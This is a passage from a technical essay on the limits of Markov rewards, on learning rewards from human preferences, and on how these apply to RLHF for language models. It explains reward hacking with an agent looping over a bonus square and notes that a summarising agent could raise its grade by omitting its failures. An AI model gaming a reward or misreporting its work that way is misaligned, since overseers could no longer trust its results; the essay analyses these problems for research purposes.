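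Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs the condition on the discount factor, but some such condition is necessary. At γ = 0.1, all the rewards after a given step can together change the return by at most about 0.11 times as much as the largest reward at that step. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 therefore order all sequences by the first step at which they differ. Rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1 produce the same order, but rescaling and adding a constant cannot turn one return into the other. This matters little in practice, since designers usually set γ to 0.9 or more.

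A more important condition is that the theorem covers all conceivable sequences, even ones the environment makes impossible. Skalse and Abate point out that the limit can disappear in a tree-shaped environment, where only one route leads to each state and rewards stop at the end of each branch. Each state then identifies the whole path to it, so a Markov reward can make the new return any function of the original return. They give this exception little weight because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would not carry over to other environments.

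The objection is strong against a reward that Alice works out state by state, but weaker if she adds Bob's running total to the state. She can then set the reward to the change in the total's square root, in any environment, without knowing the transition probabilities. If the returns are discounted, the state must also include the number of steps. Abel and Ho mention similar recent work by Ávila Pires and colleagues, whose "stock-augmented" method allows goals such as keeping a return within a given range.

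One form of caution does not even need the running total if the discount may vary. Suppose Alice's utility is 1 − 2^(−total), with no discounting of the total and no negative payments. Then a transition that pays r, followed by a history h, has a utility of

u(t·h) = (1 − 2^(−r)) + 2^(−r) · u(h)

This has the form of the Markov Reward Theorem in the previous section, with a reward of 1 − 2^(−r) and a discount of 2^(−r). Two payments of 1 give 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is 1 − 2^(−2), as required. Skalse and Abate list exponential utilities among those that Markov reward cannot express, but they assume one fixed discount factor.

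History-based reward cannot express other forms of caution either. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. Its score is its mean total minus 3 times the variance. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first payment always gives a total of 1, so it scores 1. Bowling and colleagues say that augmenting the state solves the problem. It does in this example, where a reward for finishing with a total of exactly 1 makes the right policy optimal. But augmenting the state does not express variance penalties in general, because no expected utility ranks a mixture below both its parts, as a variance penalty can. Under the same penalty, a certain 0 scores 0, a certain 10 scores 10, and an even mixture of them scores 5 − 3 × 25 = −70.

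The next table compares these objectives, leaving aside special cases and assuming that random policies count and that Markov rewards have one fixed discount factor:

| Objective | Can one number per policy rank them? | Can a history-based reward? | Can a Markov reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, shared discount factor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted sum, different discount factors | Yes | Yes | No |
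| Square root of the total | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expected value of the smaller total | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smaller of two expected totals | Yes | No | No |
| Limit on an average | Yes | No | No |
| Mean minus a variance penalty | Yes | No | No |
| Strict priority between expected totals | No | No | No |

### Staying able to return

A robot instructed to "always stay able to return to the start" must keep an option open, whether or not it ever uses it. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal because they concern both what happens and what is possible. In their definition, a modal reward may depend on the environment's transition probabilities as well as the state and action. For example, the reward might be 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the robot can't return to the start.

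In any one known environment, an ordinary Markov reward can match any modal reward, because the designer can work out the modal reward's values there and write them down. But no single ordinary reward matches a modal reward in every environment unless the modal reward is "vacuous". This half of the theorem is true by definition, since "vacuous" means that a single ordinary reward does match it everywhere. It remains to be shown that useful instructions are not vacuous.

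Suppose two houses each have a ledge with a flag below it, but only one has a ramp back up. Alice wants the robot to jump down to the flag only if it could return. She therefore prefers that it jump and wait below in the house with the ramp, and that it stay at the top in the house without one. Yet each behavior produces the same history in both houses.

None of the three restrictions causes this failure. A list of rewards, a history-based reward or another function of the returns would still give each robot the same score in both houses. The reward would have to depend on what the robot could have done, and these histories don't contain that information. If the state showed whether there was a ramp, one Markov reward would work in both houses, but Alice would have to know in advance that ramps matter.

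Skalse and Abate argue that matching a modal task separately in each environment goes against the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let agents pursue tasks in environments the designer does not know. They also give a practical reason to want modal tasks. If developers train a robot in an imperfect simulation, it may be safer to tell it to avoid states from which it could quickly reach danger, not just danger itself.

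Skalse and Abate outline a way for an agent to learn such a task without being given the transition probabilities. While learning its main task, the agent also estimates, for each state, how well it could do at the separate task of returning to the start. It multiplies the main reward by a number that is 0 when return is impossible and grows as return becomes easier. The agent can use ordinary Q-learning for the estimates, so Skalse and Abate expect the method to converge in small environments, but they did not implement or test it.

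### Learning tasks that no Markov reward expresses

An agent can learn a task that no Markov reward expresses if its learning algorithm does more than maximize a single expected sum of rewards. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for strict priority, constraints, risk and some modal tasks. For other combinations of objectives, they propose adjusting the policy in whichever direction most improves the combined score. This requires a smooth score, so they replace the minimum in the worst-off rule with a weighted average that gives most of the weight to the lowest value. They leave open how much a designer would lose by using the best available weighted sum instead.

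Changing the format is not a pure gain. Subramani and colleagues prove that each of five alternatives can express a task that the other four cannot:

- rewards with an added term for how random the policy is
- functions applied to a policy's expected return
- reward machines
- linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe what happens eventually, always or until something else happens
- long-run average reward

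A designer may therefore need one format to limit an average and another to have the robot visit places in order.

### "Reward is enough" and its critics

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximize reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that the reward should be a list of numbers. They quote Silver and colleagues' claim that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", different trade-offs over time, and risk-averse utilities.

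The theorems apply to these three examples. When the rewards share a discount factor, a Markov reward can represent exactly those trade-offs that use fixed weights. A Markov reward with a fixed discount cannot represent some trade-offs over time or most risk-averse utilities, but a scalar reward that depends on history can represent many of them. In the passage that Vamplew and colleagues quote, Silver and colleagues claim only that the reward is scalar, so the theorem on risk counts against them only if we assume that the reward is Markov and that the state omits the running total.

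Vamplew and colleagues are right that one number cannot represent strict priority, at least when random policies are included. They also argue that no fixed weighting favours certain balanced solutions. Suppose the robot can give one child the ticket, with values (1, 0) or (0, 1), or give both a smaller treat, with values (0.4, 0.4). With any positive weights, at least one of the ticket options scores higher than the treats. But a coin toss for the ticket has expected values of (0.5, 0.5), which are better for both children, so the treats are attractive only if Alice rules out random choices or cares about what each child gets after the toss. She can still make the treats optimal by rewarding that action directly, so the limitation applies to weighted sums of the two original rewards but not to all Markov rewards.

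Another dispute is over which approach is more general. Silver and colleagues say that a solution to the general problem of maximizing reward also solves special cases such as multi-objective learning. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of length one. On expressivity, the theorems support Vamplew and colleagues. Bowling and colleagues report that Miura proved lists of Markov rewards to be strictly more expressive than single ones. But a list cannot be used to choose between policies without a rule for combining its entries. Vamplew and colleagues also claim that multi-objective methods can directly optimize any desired measure of utility. This is hard to reconcile with Subramani and colleagues' conclusion that the most expressive formats are generally intractable.

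These theorems neither prove nor refute the main claim of *Reward is Enough*, that maximizing some reward in a rich environment would produce intelligence. An agent could become intelligent in this way even if no reward expressed certain other goals. Bowling and colleagues likewise treat the claim as separate from Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which is about goals. Precup and Singh co-wrote both *Reward is Enough* and the 2021 paper that proved the impossibility theorem.

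The theorems also don't settle the biological argument. Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals have many drives and that food is worth more to a hungry animal, so the trade-off between drives changes with context. But a single Markov reward can be higher for food when the animal is hungry, as long as the state includes hunger. To show that one number is not enough, they would need an animal whose preferences follow something like strict priority, and a changing trade-off is not evidence of that.

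Vamplew and colleagues argue that keeping rewards separate helps an agent adapt when priorities change. An agent that receives a total reward of 3 cannot tell whether it earned 2 for safety and 1 for speed or the reverse. If Alice later doubles the weight on safety, an agent that received both numbers can reuse its experience, while an agent that received only the total has to learn again. This is a good reason to keep the numbers separate even when a weighted sum expresses Alice's goal perfectly at every moment. They also argue that separate numbers make it easier to explain a decision and to find out which trade-off went wrong.

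Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, propose eliminating the reward function. Their agent maximizes the probability of completing a goal without violating a constraint, and takes the quickest of the routes that are equally likely to succeed. Markov reward can express the first part of this objective. Their equation for the probability has the same form as a value equation in which the reward is the chance of succeeding at the current step and the discount is the chance that the task continues. They object to reward for other reasons, mainly that separate records of successes and violations are easier to interpret, verify and reuse in new tasks.

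Vamplew and colleagues' remaining argument is about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects and, to get more, learns to use tools, persuade people and build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which an AI system takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2022) brought the dispute to the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people want.

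The pebble example is dangerous because the reward leaves out almost everything people care about. A Markov reward could include a penalty for harming people, and a list of rewards could also omit it. The theorems become relevant if safety requires strict priority or a limit on the average amount of harm, because no weight on harm expresses either requirement exactly. Even then, developers can use existing algorithms for strict priority and constraints.

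## Learned rewards compared with hand-written rewards

An expressivity theorem establishes whether a class of reward functions contains one that fits the task. Even if it does, Alice may not find that function, whether she writes the reward herself or fits it to data. If she does find it, Bob may still fail to learn the intended behaviour from it.

### From existence to training

Whether a suitable reward exists depends only on the task, the environment and the class of rewards. For example, no Markov reward on the two original states fits the XOR task, so no method of writing or learning a reward can find one.

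Even when a suitable reward exists, a person may be unable to write it. Skalse and Abate point out that to write a reward for "always stay able to return to the start", the designer would have to list by hand every state from which the robot can get back. Reward values are also hard to set. Abel and colleagues cite Michael Littman and colleagues' remark that it is difficult to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

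Data may also fail to identify a suitable reward. Suppose Alice compares routes on the nine squares and fits a reward to her choices, but none of the routes enters the fire. If the plain flag-and-fire reward agrees with every choice she made, so does a reward that also gives 5 for entering the fire.

Finally, training can fail even with a good reward. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, trained simulated robot arms on eight tasks for up to a million steps each. They compared a hand-written reward for progress, a reward for success alone, and a reward for success with guidance from a learned model. No run solved the assembly task with any of the three. Another algorithm or a longer run might have succeeded, so this does not show that the rewards were wrong. Training a system on a reward also does not necessarily make that reward the system's own aim. Abel and colleagues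 leave open whether reward can produce the right kind of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

### Fitting a Markov reward to four comparisons

One could respond that the impossibility theorem limits only hand-written rewards, so learning the reward from human judgements avoids the limit. The XOR task is small enough to check this claim in full.

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a judge sees two trajectories, or two short segments of trajectories, and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to many such choices. They usually connect rewards to choices through the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes as the standard statistical abstraction for comparisons of this kind. The probability that the judge prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

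P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G(A) − G(B)))

where G is the total reward the model gives to a trajectory. Equal totals mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 3 means about 95%. For each comparison, the loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice the judge actually made. A model that treats every comparison as a coin toss has an average loss of ln 2, about 0.693. A model that predicts every choice correctly and confidently has a loss close to 0.

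Alice now compares each good trajectory with each bad one and always picks the good one. As before, a₁ and a₂ are the rewards for actions 1 and 2 on the left, and b₁ and b₂ are those on the right. Let x = a₁ − a₂ and y = γ(b₂ − b₁). A Markov reward then gives her choices these leads:

| Alice's choice | Lead in total reward |
|---|---|
| 12 over 11 | y |
| 12 over 22 | x |
| 21 over 11 | −x |
| 21 over 22 | −y |

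A lead in one row is always an equal deficit in another. The two rows that contain x have a combined loss of

ln(1 + e^−x) + ln(1 + e^x) = ln(2 + e^x + e^−x)

which is smallest at x = 0, where it equals 2 ln 2. The same holds for y. If the four comparisons are equally frequent, the best fit therefore has x = y = 0. Both actions then earn the same reward in each state, so the reward gives Bob no reason to prefer any policy, and the average loss is exactly ln 2. Four million comparisons in the same proportions lead to the same result as four. A larger neural network does not help either, because a model that scores one step at a time can produce only four different numbers here, whatever its size.

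If the comparisons are not equally frequent, the loss can fall without the reward becoming more useful. Suppose "12 over 11" appears three times as often as each of the others. The best fit then has x = 0 and y = ln 3, about 1.10, and the average loss drops to about 0.606. But this reward gives 12 and 22 the same return and ranks both above 21 and 11, so Bob may settle on 22, which Alice rejects.

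A model that takes both steps as input can reward the second action differently depending on the first. If it scores both good trajectories d higher than both bad ones, the average loss is ln(1 + e^−d). This is about 0.127 at d = 2 and 0.007 at d = 5, and approaches 0 as d grows.

Alice could have written this history-based reward by hand, and any Markov reward she wrote would have failed just as the fitted one did. The limit comes from the reward function's inputs and how it combines the steps, not from whether a person or an algorithm chose the numbers.

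Skalse and Abate warn, based on their theorems, that most reward-learning algorithms try to fit a single Markov reward to their data, and that in many situations such a model is misspecified. No choice of its parameters then matches the preferences that produced the data. In the XOR example, this misspecification keeps the loss at ln 2, but with real judges a high loss could equally come from careless or inconsistent choices.

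Some preferences may not show up in the comparisons. The taxi in the previous section must be no more than ten minutes late on average. A judge who compares two trips sees only those two trips, so the judge's choices do not reveal a limit on the average, even to a model that is given both trips in full.

### Reward models that read more than one step

The theorem also applies to learned rewards when the reward model scores each step from its state and action alone and then adds up the scores, because such a model is Markov. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) calls this approach the de facto standard and cites *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Paul Christiano and colleagues, 2017).

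Recent papers still use reward models that score individual steps. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) defines the unknown reward as a function of state and action. The model in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts a reward for each step of a clip and aggregates these rewards. It also predicts the reasons for the judge's choice. A model that scores each step separately has the same limits however long the clips people judge, because its reward still doesn't depend on history.

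Developers can instead give the reward model a memory, h, which it updates at every step, so that the reward is R(s, a, h) instead of R(s, a). Early and colleagues tested this on several tasks. In one, an agent has to collect a key before a treasure zone gives any reward, but the state contains only the agent's position. Over ten repeats, the mean squared error in predicting a trajectory's return was 7.76 for the model without memory and 0.39 for the memory model that did best on average across the tasks.

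Early and colleagues trained these models on the total return of each trajectory, which a program calculated. The result therefore shows that a model with memory can recover a known history-based reward, but it doesn't show how well the model would capture human judgements. They also swapped some of the labels to imitate errors by judges. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of them before their best model did as badly as the per-step model with perfect labels.

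During training, the agent received both the model's rewards and its memory. Agents that received the true rewards without the hidden information performed poorly, as did the agent without a record in Donnelly and colleagues' experiment. In two of the five tasks, agents with the learned rewards and memory did better than agents with the true rewards and memory. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned memory was easier to use.

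The memory can also represent something in the judge's mind, such as a mood or a bias. Early and colleagues mention the peak-end rule, a tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end. A model that captures this bias will predict the judge's choices more accurately, but Alice may not want Bob to act on the bias. If judges overlook a route's danger because the route ended well, an accurate model of their judgements will reward dangerous routes that end well.

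Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, tested per-step and sequence models on comparisons made by people. For simulated walking and running and for the mazes, the labels came from 100 judges. For robot-arm tasks, they came from ten. The sequence model in this table is PrefMMT, an earlier design that uses a transformer, a type of neural network that can relate distant steps to each other:

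| Task | Per-step model | Sequence model |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, average score | 60.7 | 77.4 |
| Large maze, score | 6.4 | 36.8 |
| Closing a window, success rate | 75.4% | 74.4% |

The sequence model clearly leads in the first two rows. On the window task the two models perform about equally, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to a fixed sequence of movements on which the judges hardly disagreed. The models also differ in architecture, so the ability to read several steps may not explain the whole gap.

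The maze task is to reach a goal, and a reward for arriving there is Markov, just like the reward for the flag on the nine squares. Yuan and colleagues describe the maze result as a structural limitation of Markov reward models, which is too strong if it means that no Markov reward would work. The score of 6.4 shows that this model did not learn a useful Markov reward from the labels. In the XOR example, no suitable Markov reward exists, so better labels would not have helped.

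Guarantees for reward learning may also assume that the reward model can represent the objective, which an expressivity theorem puts in doubt. In *RLAF* (2025), an automaton instead of a human compares segments and supplies the preferences. The paper proves that the method learns a nearly optimal policy for a history-based objective if the preferences are consistent, the agent explores enough and the reward model is expressive enough. If a per-step model can't represent the objective, the last condition fails and the guarantee does not apply.

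A learned reward can also be based on less information than a Markov reward, which can depend on the full state. The reward model in *Rewarding DINO* takes two camera images and a written goal as input, and has no memory. Krack and colleagues acknowledge that its output is not a function of the true state, because the images may hide something that matters to the task. If an object is out of sight, the model has to give the same reward wherever that object is, while a Markov reward could depend on its position. They say that a model with memory, or one that takes the whole trajectory as input, could be theoretically sound. In their experiments, the two cameras usually show the whole scene, so the problem is mostly theoretical.

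### Labels that fit many rewards

Letting a model read the whole trajectory does not identify which reward Alice intended among those that fit the data. It can make the choice harder, because a larger class of reward functions usually contains more that agree with the same labels.

Some methods for learning from demonstration treat the order of the frames in an expert's video as a measure of progress, so later frames earn more reward. Krack and colleagues give the example of a recording in which the expert moves the robot away from a drawer before closing it. A reward trained on that recording would encourage the robot to move away first. The video fits both the goal of closing the drawer and the goal of copying this route.

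To avoid this, Krack and colleagues train on pairs of situations from both expert and random movements, and use existing hand-written rewards to label the better one in each pair. Their learned reward is therefore a copy of the hand-written ones, but it works from camera images. Its training tasks included opening a drawer but not closing one. It ranked 93% of pairs correctly for opening and 51% for closing, which is about as good as guessing. This comparison exaggerates the failure, because the hand-written reward for closing is almost always zero when the robot moves at random. On expert trajectories, agreement between the learned and hand-written rankings fell only from 0.94 for opening to 0.72 for closing, on a scale where 1 means an identical order.

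Developers also have to choose how much of a trajectory each judgement should cover. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated judgements of whole trajectories. With shorter segments, the results would depend more on assumptions about how people judge unfinished behaviour. But comparing whole trajectories makes it harder to tell which steps made one better than the other.

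### Judges who miss the difference

Yuan and colleagues flipped some of their human labels to test how the models performed with more errors. When they flipped an extra 30%, the sequence model's average walking and running score fell from 77.4 to 57.0. A per-step model that filtered out suspicious labels scored 59.8. With labels this poor, filtering helped more than reading the whole sequence. PrefMoE, the model Yuan and colleagues propose, combines four sequence scorers so that they can specialize in different judges' criteria. It kept 88% of its original score of 84.3.

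Random flips are the simplest kind of error. Xing studies a kind that depends on what the judge is looking at. The log odds of a choice are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of making it. In the Bradley-Terry model, they equal the difference between the two rewards. Xing replaces this with

log odds = η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference the judge would find after careful thought, β is how much attention this difference gets, and η is a bias, for example towards the option shown first. Both β and η may vary from one comparison to the next. The formula is an assumption. Economic theory about costly attention motivates it, and Xing shows that it holds exactly in one special case, but does not derive it in general.

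Suppose judges choose one answer over another 60% of the time, which corresponds to log odds of about 0.4. With no bias, the difference in reward could be 0.4 with an attention of 1, or 4 with an attention of 0.1. The Bradley-Terry model gives a small difference in both cases, although in the second the judges are missing a large one. Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate reward, attention and bias, so collecting more of the same labels would not distinguish the two cases.

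Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most judges are right about every pair. In Xing's example, careful thought would give options A, B and C values of 2, 1 and 0. At one of the scales Xing considers, 60% of judges choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C. No three Bradley-Terry rewards fit these percentages exactly. A would have to lead B by 0.4 and B lead C by 2, so A should lead C by 2.4, but the choices between A and C imply a lead of only 0.4. If each pair is equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C 0, which ranks B first although most judges prefer A to B.

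In the XOR task, a single score for each whole trajectory fits all of Alice's choices, and the failure comes from having to build that score from separate steps. But in Xing's example, no single score for each option fits, so a model that reads more of the trajectory doesn't help. Xing proves that suitable scores exist exactly when the log odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Passing this test doesn't prove that a reward is good, because a consistent bias, such as a liking for familiar formats, also passes.

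Low attention also makes labels less informative. Suppose a judge has no bias, the true difference is either 1 or −1, and Alice wants at most a 5% chance of getting the sign wrong. Xing's lower bound implies that she needs at least 4 labels if β is 1 and at least 325 if β is 0.1. If β is 0, no number of labels is enough.

Xing looked for loops of this kind in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After filtering, the data contained 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log odds that one score per model cannot represent was 4.2% of the total, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, and the evidence for it weakens to p = 0.06 if ties count as half a win. The votes also combine many people and questions, which can produce loops even when nobody's attention lapses. The test covers only one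 score per language model, so it does not show that a reward model that reads each question and answer would fail.

Xing also suggests that developers record how long judges take to choose, which may help where collecting more votes does not. In an experiment Xing analysed, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The choices revealed which bar was closer but almost nothing about how large the difference was. Response times carried some information about its size, averaging 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. These people were comparing angles, not stating preferences, so whether response times are as useful for judging an AI system's behaviour remains to be tested.

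### High scores for unwanted behaviour

A reward model can rank every trajectory in its data correctly and still give its highest score to behaviour nobody has judged. Training an agent on this reward makes the problem more likely to matter, because training searches for whatever scores highest. Reward hacking is when an agent earns a high reward in a way its developers did not want.

Suppose most of the trajectories Alice liked on the dry nine squares passed through the centre. Her fitted reward gives 1 for reaching the flag, −1 for entering the fire and 0.2 for each step onto the centre square. With γ = 0.9, going up, right, up and right earns 0.18 for the centre and 0.729 for the flag, or about 0.91. A robot that enters the centre in two moves and then steps back and forth between it and a neighbouring square forever earns about 0.95. The fitted reward can fit all of Alice's comparisons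 if none of them included such a trajectory.

This reward is Markov, but a history-based reward can contain the same kind of mistake. The plain flag reward would have worked, so a suitable reward does exist. The failure occurs because the data did not fully determine the reward and training exploits that gap.

*Rewarding DINO* limits the damage from errors in the learned score. Krack and colleagues reward the robot for success and add γφ(s′) − φ(s) at each step, rather than training it directly on the learned score φ. Here s is the old state, s′ is the new one and γ is the discount factor, which is 0.9 in this example. If φ is 0.2 at the centre and 0 elsewhere, the robot gains 0.18 when it enters the centre and loses 0.2 when it leaves one step later. Discounted to the moment of entry, the loss is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the two cancel and circling earns nothing. In general, such additions leave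 the optimal policy unchanged, so an error in φ can slow learning but cannot make the wrong policy optimal.

This protection requires φ to be a function of the state, but Krack and colleagues say their image-based score is not. It also requires a trustworthy basic reward to add the learned score to. In their simulations, the program can check whether the robot has succeeded. When human judgements are the only evidence of success, Alice has no such check, and errors in the learned reward can change which behaviour is optimal.

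## Whether the limits matter for aligning large language models

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, and then often use reinforcement learning to make its responses more useful and less harmful. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) both cite the 2021 theorem as a limit that bears on language. But the XOR example works only because its states leave out part of the past, and in the usual description of text generation, the state includes all the preceding text.

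### A score for the whole response

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out the usual description. The state is the prompt plus every token written so far, and the action is the next token. The episode stops when the model writes an end token or reaches a maximum length. Each action adds its token to the end of the state, so no state recurs, and only one sequence of tokens leads from the prompt to any given state.

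Let R(x, y) be any score for a complete response y to a prompt x. Alice can use the reward

r(s, a) = R(x, y) if action a ends the response, and 0 otherwise.

The last state contains the prompt and the whole response except its final token, which is the action. The reward is therefore a function of only the current state and action, which makes it Markov, even if R depends on whether the last sentence answers a question in the first.

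The return equals R(x, y) because developers usually don't discount. *Hista and Numca* (2026), for example, uses the same last-token reward with a discount factor of 1. With a factor of 0.999, a response of 1,000 tokens would keep about 37% of its score, so training would favor short answers.

Within one response, then, the Markov restriction still lets Alice express any ranking of the possible responses to a prompt, provided she can give each one a number that fits its rank. Text normally falls under Skalse and Abate's exception for tree-shaped environments. They gave this exception little weight and objected that the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, but a grader that reads text can score responses that nobody has listed in advance.

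Developers use a second description, in which the prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and the episode ends after one step. *CPGD* (2025) calls the first description token-level and the second response-level. A Markov reward leaves out no history in the response-level version, because there are no earlier steps.

A reward R(x, y) still can't express some goals. If Alice wants a model to write only what it believes, R(x, y) gives the same reward to a model that believes a sentence and one that writes the same sentence without believing it. It also can't distinguish two policies that differ only in how they would continue a text that neither ever writes. The 2021 theorem still applies to such sets of policies, but this limit doesn't matter to a developer who cares only about the responses.

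A suitable score may also be hard to learn from. Han and Hu explain that measuring each token's contribution would require estimating the value of partial responses, which is often difficult. Many methods therefore apply the whole response's score to every token. If one bad line makes a 2,000-token proof fail, training discourages the good lines too, and only many other samples can correct this.

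### What developers score in practice

The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook describes several sources of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a model that is trained on people's comparisons and scores complete responses. Training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, took about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed.

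For mathematics or programming, a program can often check the result. The open model Tülu 3 was trained with such checks on about 10,000 prompts, after a stage with about a million preference pairs. DeepSeek R1's main stage of reinforcement learning used automatic checks, and later training used a mixture of checked problems and reward-model scores. Lambert also covers rubrics, which are criteria written for a single prompt, as a form of feedback from AI graders.

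A reward model, an automatic check and a rubric grader can all be written as R(x, y) if they read the complete response. Developers can also spread the reward across the tokens of the response. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) allows a reward of 0 or 1 at each token and arranges these rewards to favour early solutions.

Some recent models learn part of their final behaviour by imitation, without a reward. Lambert describes a recipe in which developers train several specialist models, partly with reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to imitate them. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists. A theorem about rewards applies to the specialists' reinforcement learning, but not directly to the imitation.

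### Agents that lose part of the record

An AI agent may work for hours, running commands and reading the results. If its state is the full transcript, the argument above still holds, because each command, result or message from the user makes the transcript longer. But the transcript can become too long for the model to read. If the developer then cuts the oldest part or replaces it with a summary, the agent can see the same text after two different histories.

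Suppose an agent has to run two jobs on different servers, North and South, in either order. After the first job, a summary that says only "First job done" replaces the transcript. If a grader scores each job from the text the agent can see and adds up the scores, Alice faces the XOR task again. No such reward ranks both correct orders (North then South, South then North) above both mistakes (North twice, South twice).

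A grader that reads the full log can give 1 for using both servers and 0 otherwise. An agent that always uses North first and South second earns 1. But if the user picks the first server by tossing a coin, an agent without memory can't tell which server is left and will be right only half the time, even though the reward is correct.

| The grader reads | The agent sees | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
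| Full log | Full log | Neither lacks information from the log |
| Full log | Summary | The agent may not know which action the grader will reward |
| Summary | Full log | The grader must score different histories alike if their summaries match |
| Summary | Summary | Both problems can occur |

Adding the name of the first server to the summary solves both problems in this example. If the agent writes its own summaries, each summary is one of its actions, so a grader that reads the full log can reward useful summaries through the final result. If the grader reads only the summary, the agent can raise its score by leaving out its failures.

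### Graders that read one step

Process reward models, which Lambert's textbook discusses, score the steps of a solution instead of the finished response. Whether such a model brings back the Markov restriction depends on how much of the text it takes as input.

Suppose a pen costs five dollars, and a model has to write the price as a number x. Its first step is either "Let x be the price in dollars" or "Let x be the price in cents", and its second is either "x = 5" or "x = 500". Dollars with 5 and cents with 500 are correct. A grader that scores each step alone and adds the scores gives "x = 5" the same score after either first step. The two correct solutions therefore have the same combined score as the two wrong ones, so the grader can't rank both correct solutions above both wrong ones.

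Scoring each step separately can still favour one correct solution. If "dollars" and "x = 5" score 1 each and the other steps score 0, the correct solution in dollars gets 2, the two wrong solutions get 1 each, and the correct solution in cents gets 0. That is enough for a developer who needs only one correct way to solve this problem, but not for one who wants to recognise correct work in general.

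Developers can score individual steps without meeting this limit if the grader reads the prompt and all the earlier steps along with the current one. Checking the finished solution also works.

Adding up step scores can cause a different problem. If each valid step earns 0.1 and a correct final answer earns 1, ten valid but needless steps add as much reward as the correct answer. Alice can fix this reward by no longer rewarding needless steps, so the goal can still be expressed.

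### Goals that concern many responses

Developers sometimes care about a set of responses rather than each one alone. For example, a programmer may ask for two attempts at a problem and need only one to work.

Suppose a model will face one of two problems with equal probability. It knows two methods, each of which solves only one of the problems, and it can't tell which method suits which problem. It makes two separate attempts at whichever problem it gets:

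| Policy | Success rate on each problem | Average success of one try | Average chance that at least one of two tries succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the first method | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always use the second method | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin before each try | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The coin-tossing policy is best for the programmer, because both tries fail only a quarter of the time. No reward for single responses can rank it first. Its expected reward on each problem is the average of the two methods' expected rewards, so its overall value can't exceed those of both other policies.

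Skalse and Abate's theorem on several objectives leads to the same conclusion, because the last column is not a weighted sum of the two success rates. Applying their theorem to language models is an inference. Subramani and colleagues also found objectives that no function that assigns a number to each individual trajectory can express.

Alice can solve the problem by scoring the two tries together, with a reward of 1 if either succeeds. The last column of the table then shows the expected reward. If the model can also read its first try before writing the second, it can use one method and then the other, and succeed every time.

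Sampling a group of responses to each prompt, as many training methods already do, is not the same as rewarding the group as a whole. Han and Hu describe methods that subtract the group's average score from each response's score. If one of two responses succeeds, it gets +0.5 and the other gets −0.5. The subtraction makes learning less noisy, but the model still learns to raise the expected score of a single response. The failed response gets no credit for being different from the successful one.

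Consistency is another goal of this kind. Suppose a model screens job applications, and Alice wants the same verdict on two applications that differ only in the applicant's name. She accepts "yes to both" and "no to both", and rejects the two mixed policies. If the grader scores one verdict at a time, the two accepted policies have the same total value as the two rejected ones, as in XOR. If Alice knows the right verdict, she can reward it on each application. Otherwise, she has to score the two verdicts together.

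### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, so training does not maximize expected reward alone. The reference model is often the language model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the reference model's.

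*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) splits the penalty into two parts. The first adds β times the logarithm of the reference model's probability for the chosen token. Since the reference model stays fixed, this part is an ordinary Markov reward. The second is a bonus for randomness in the new model's choices, and it depends on that model's probabilities as well as on the chosen token. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) applies the combined penalty at every token and adds the reward model's score at the end.

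The best policy under the combined objective gives each response the probability

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

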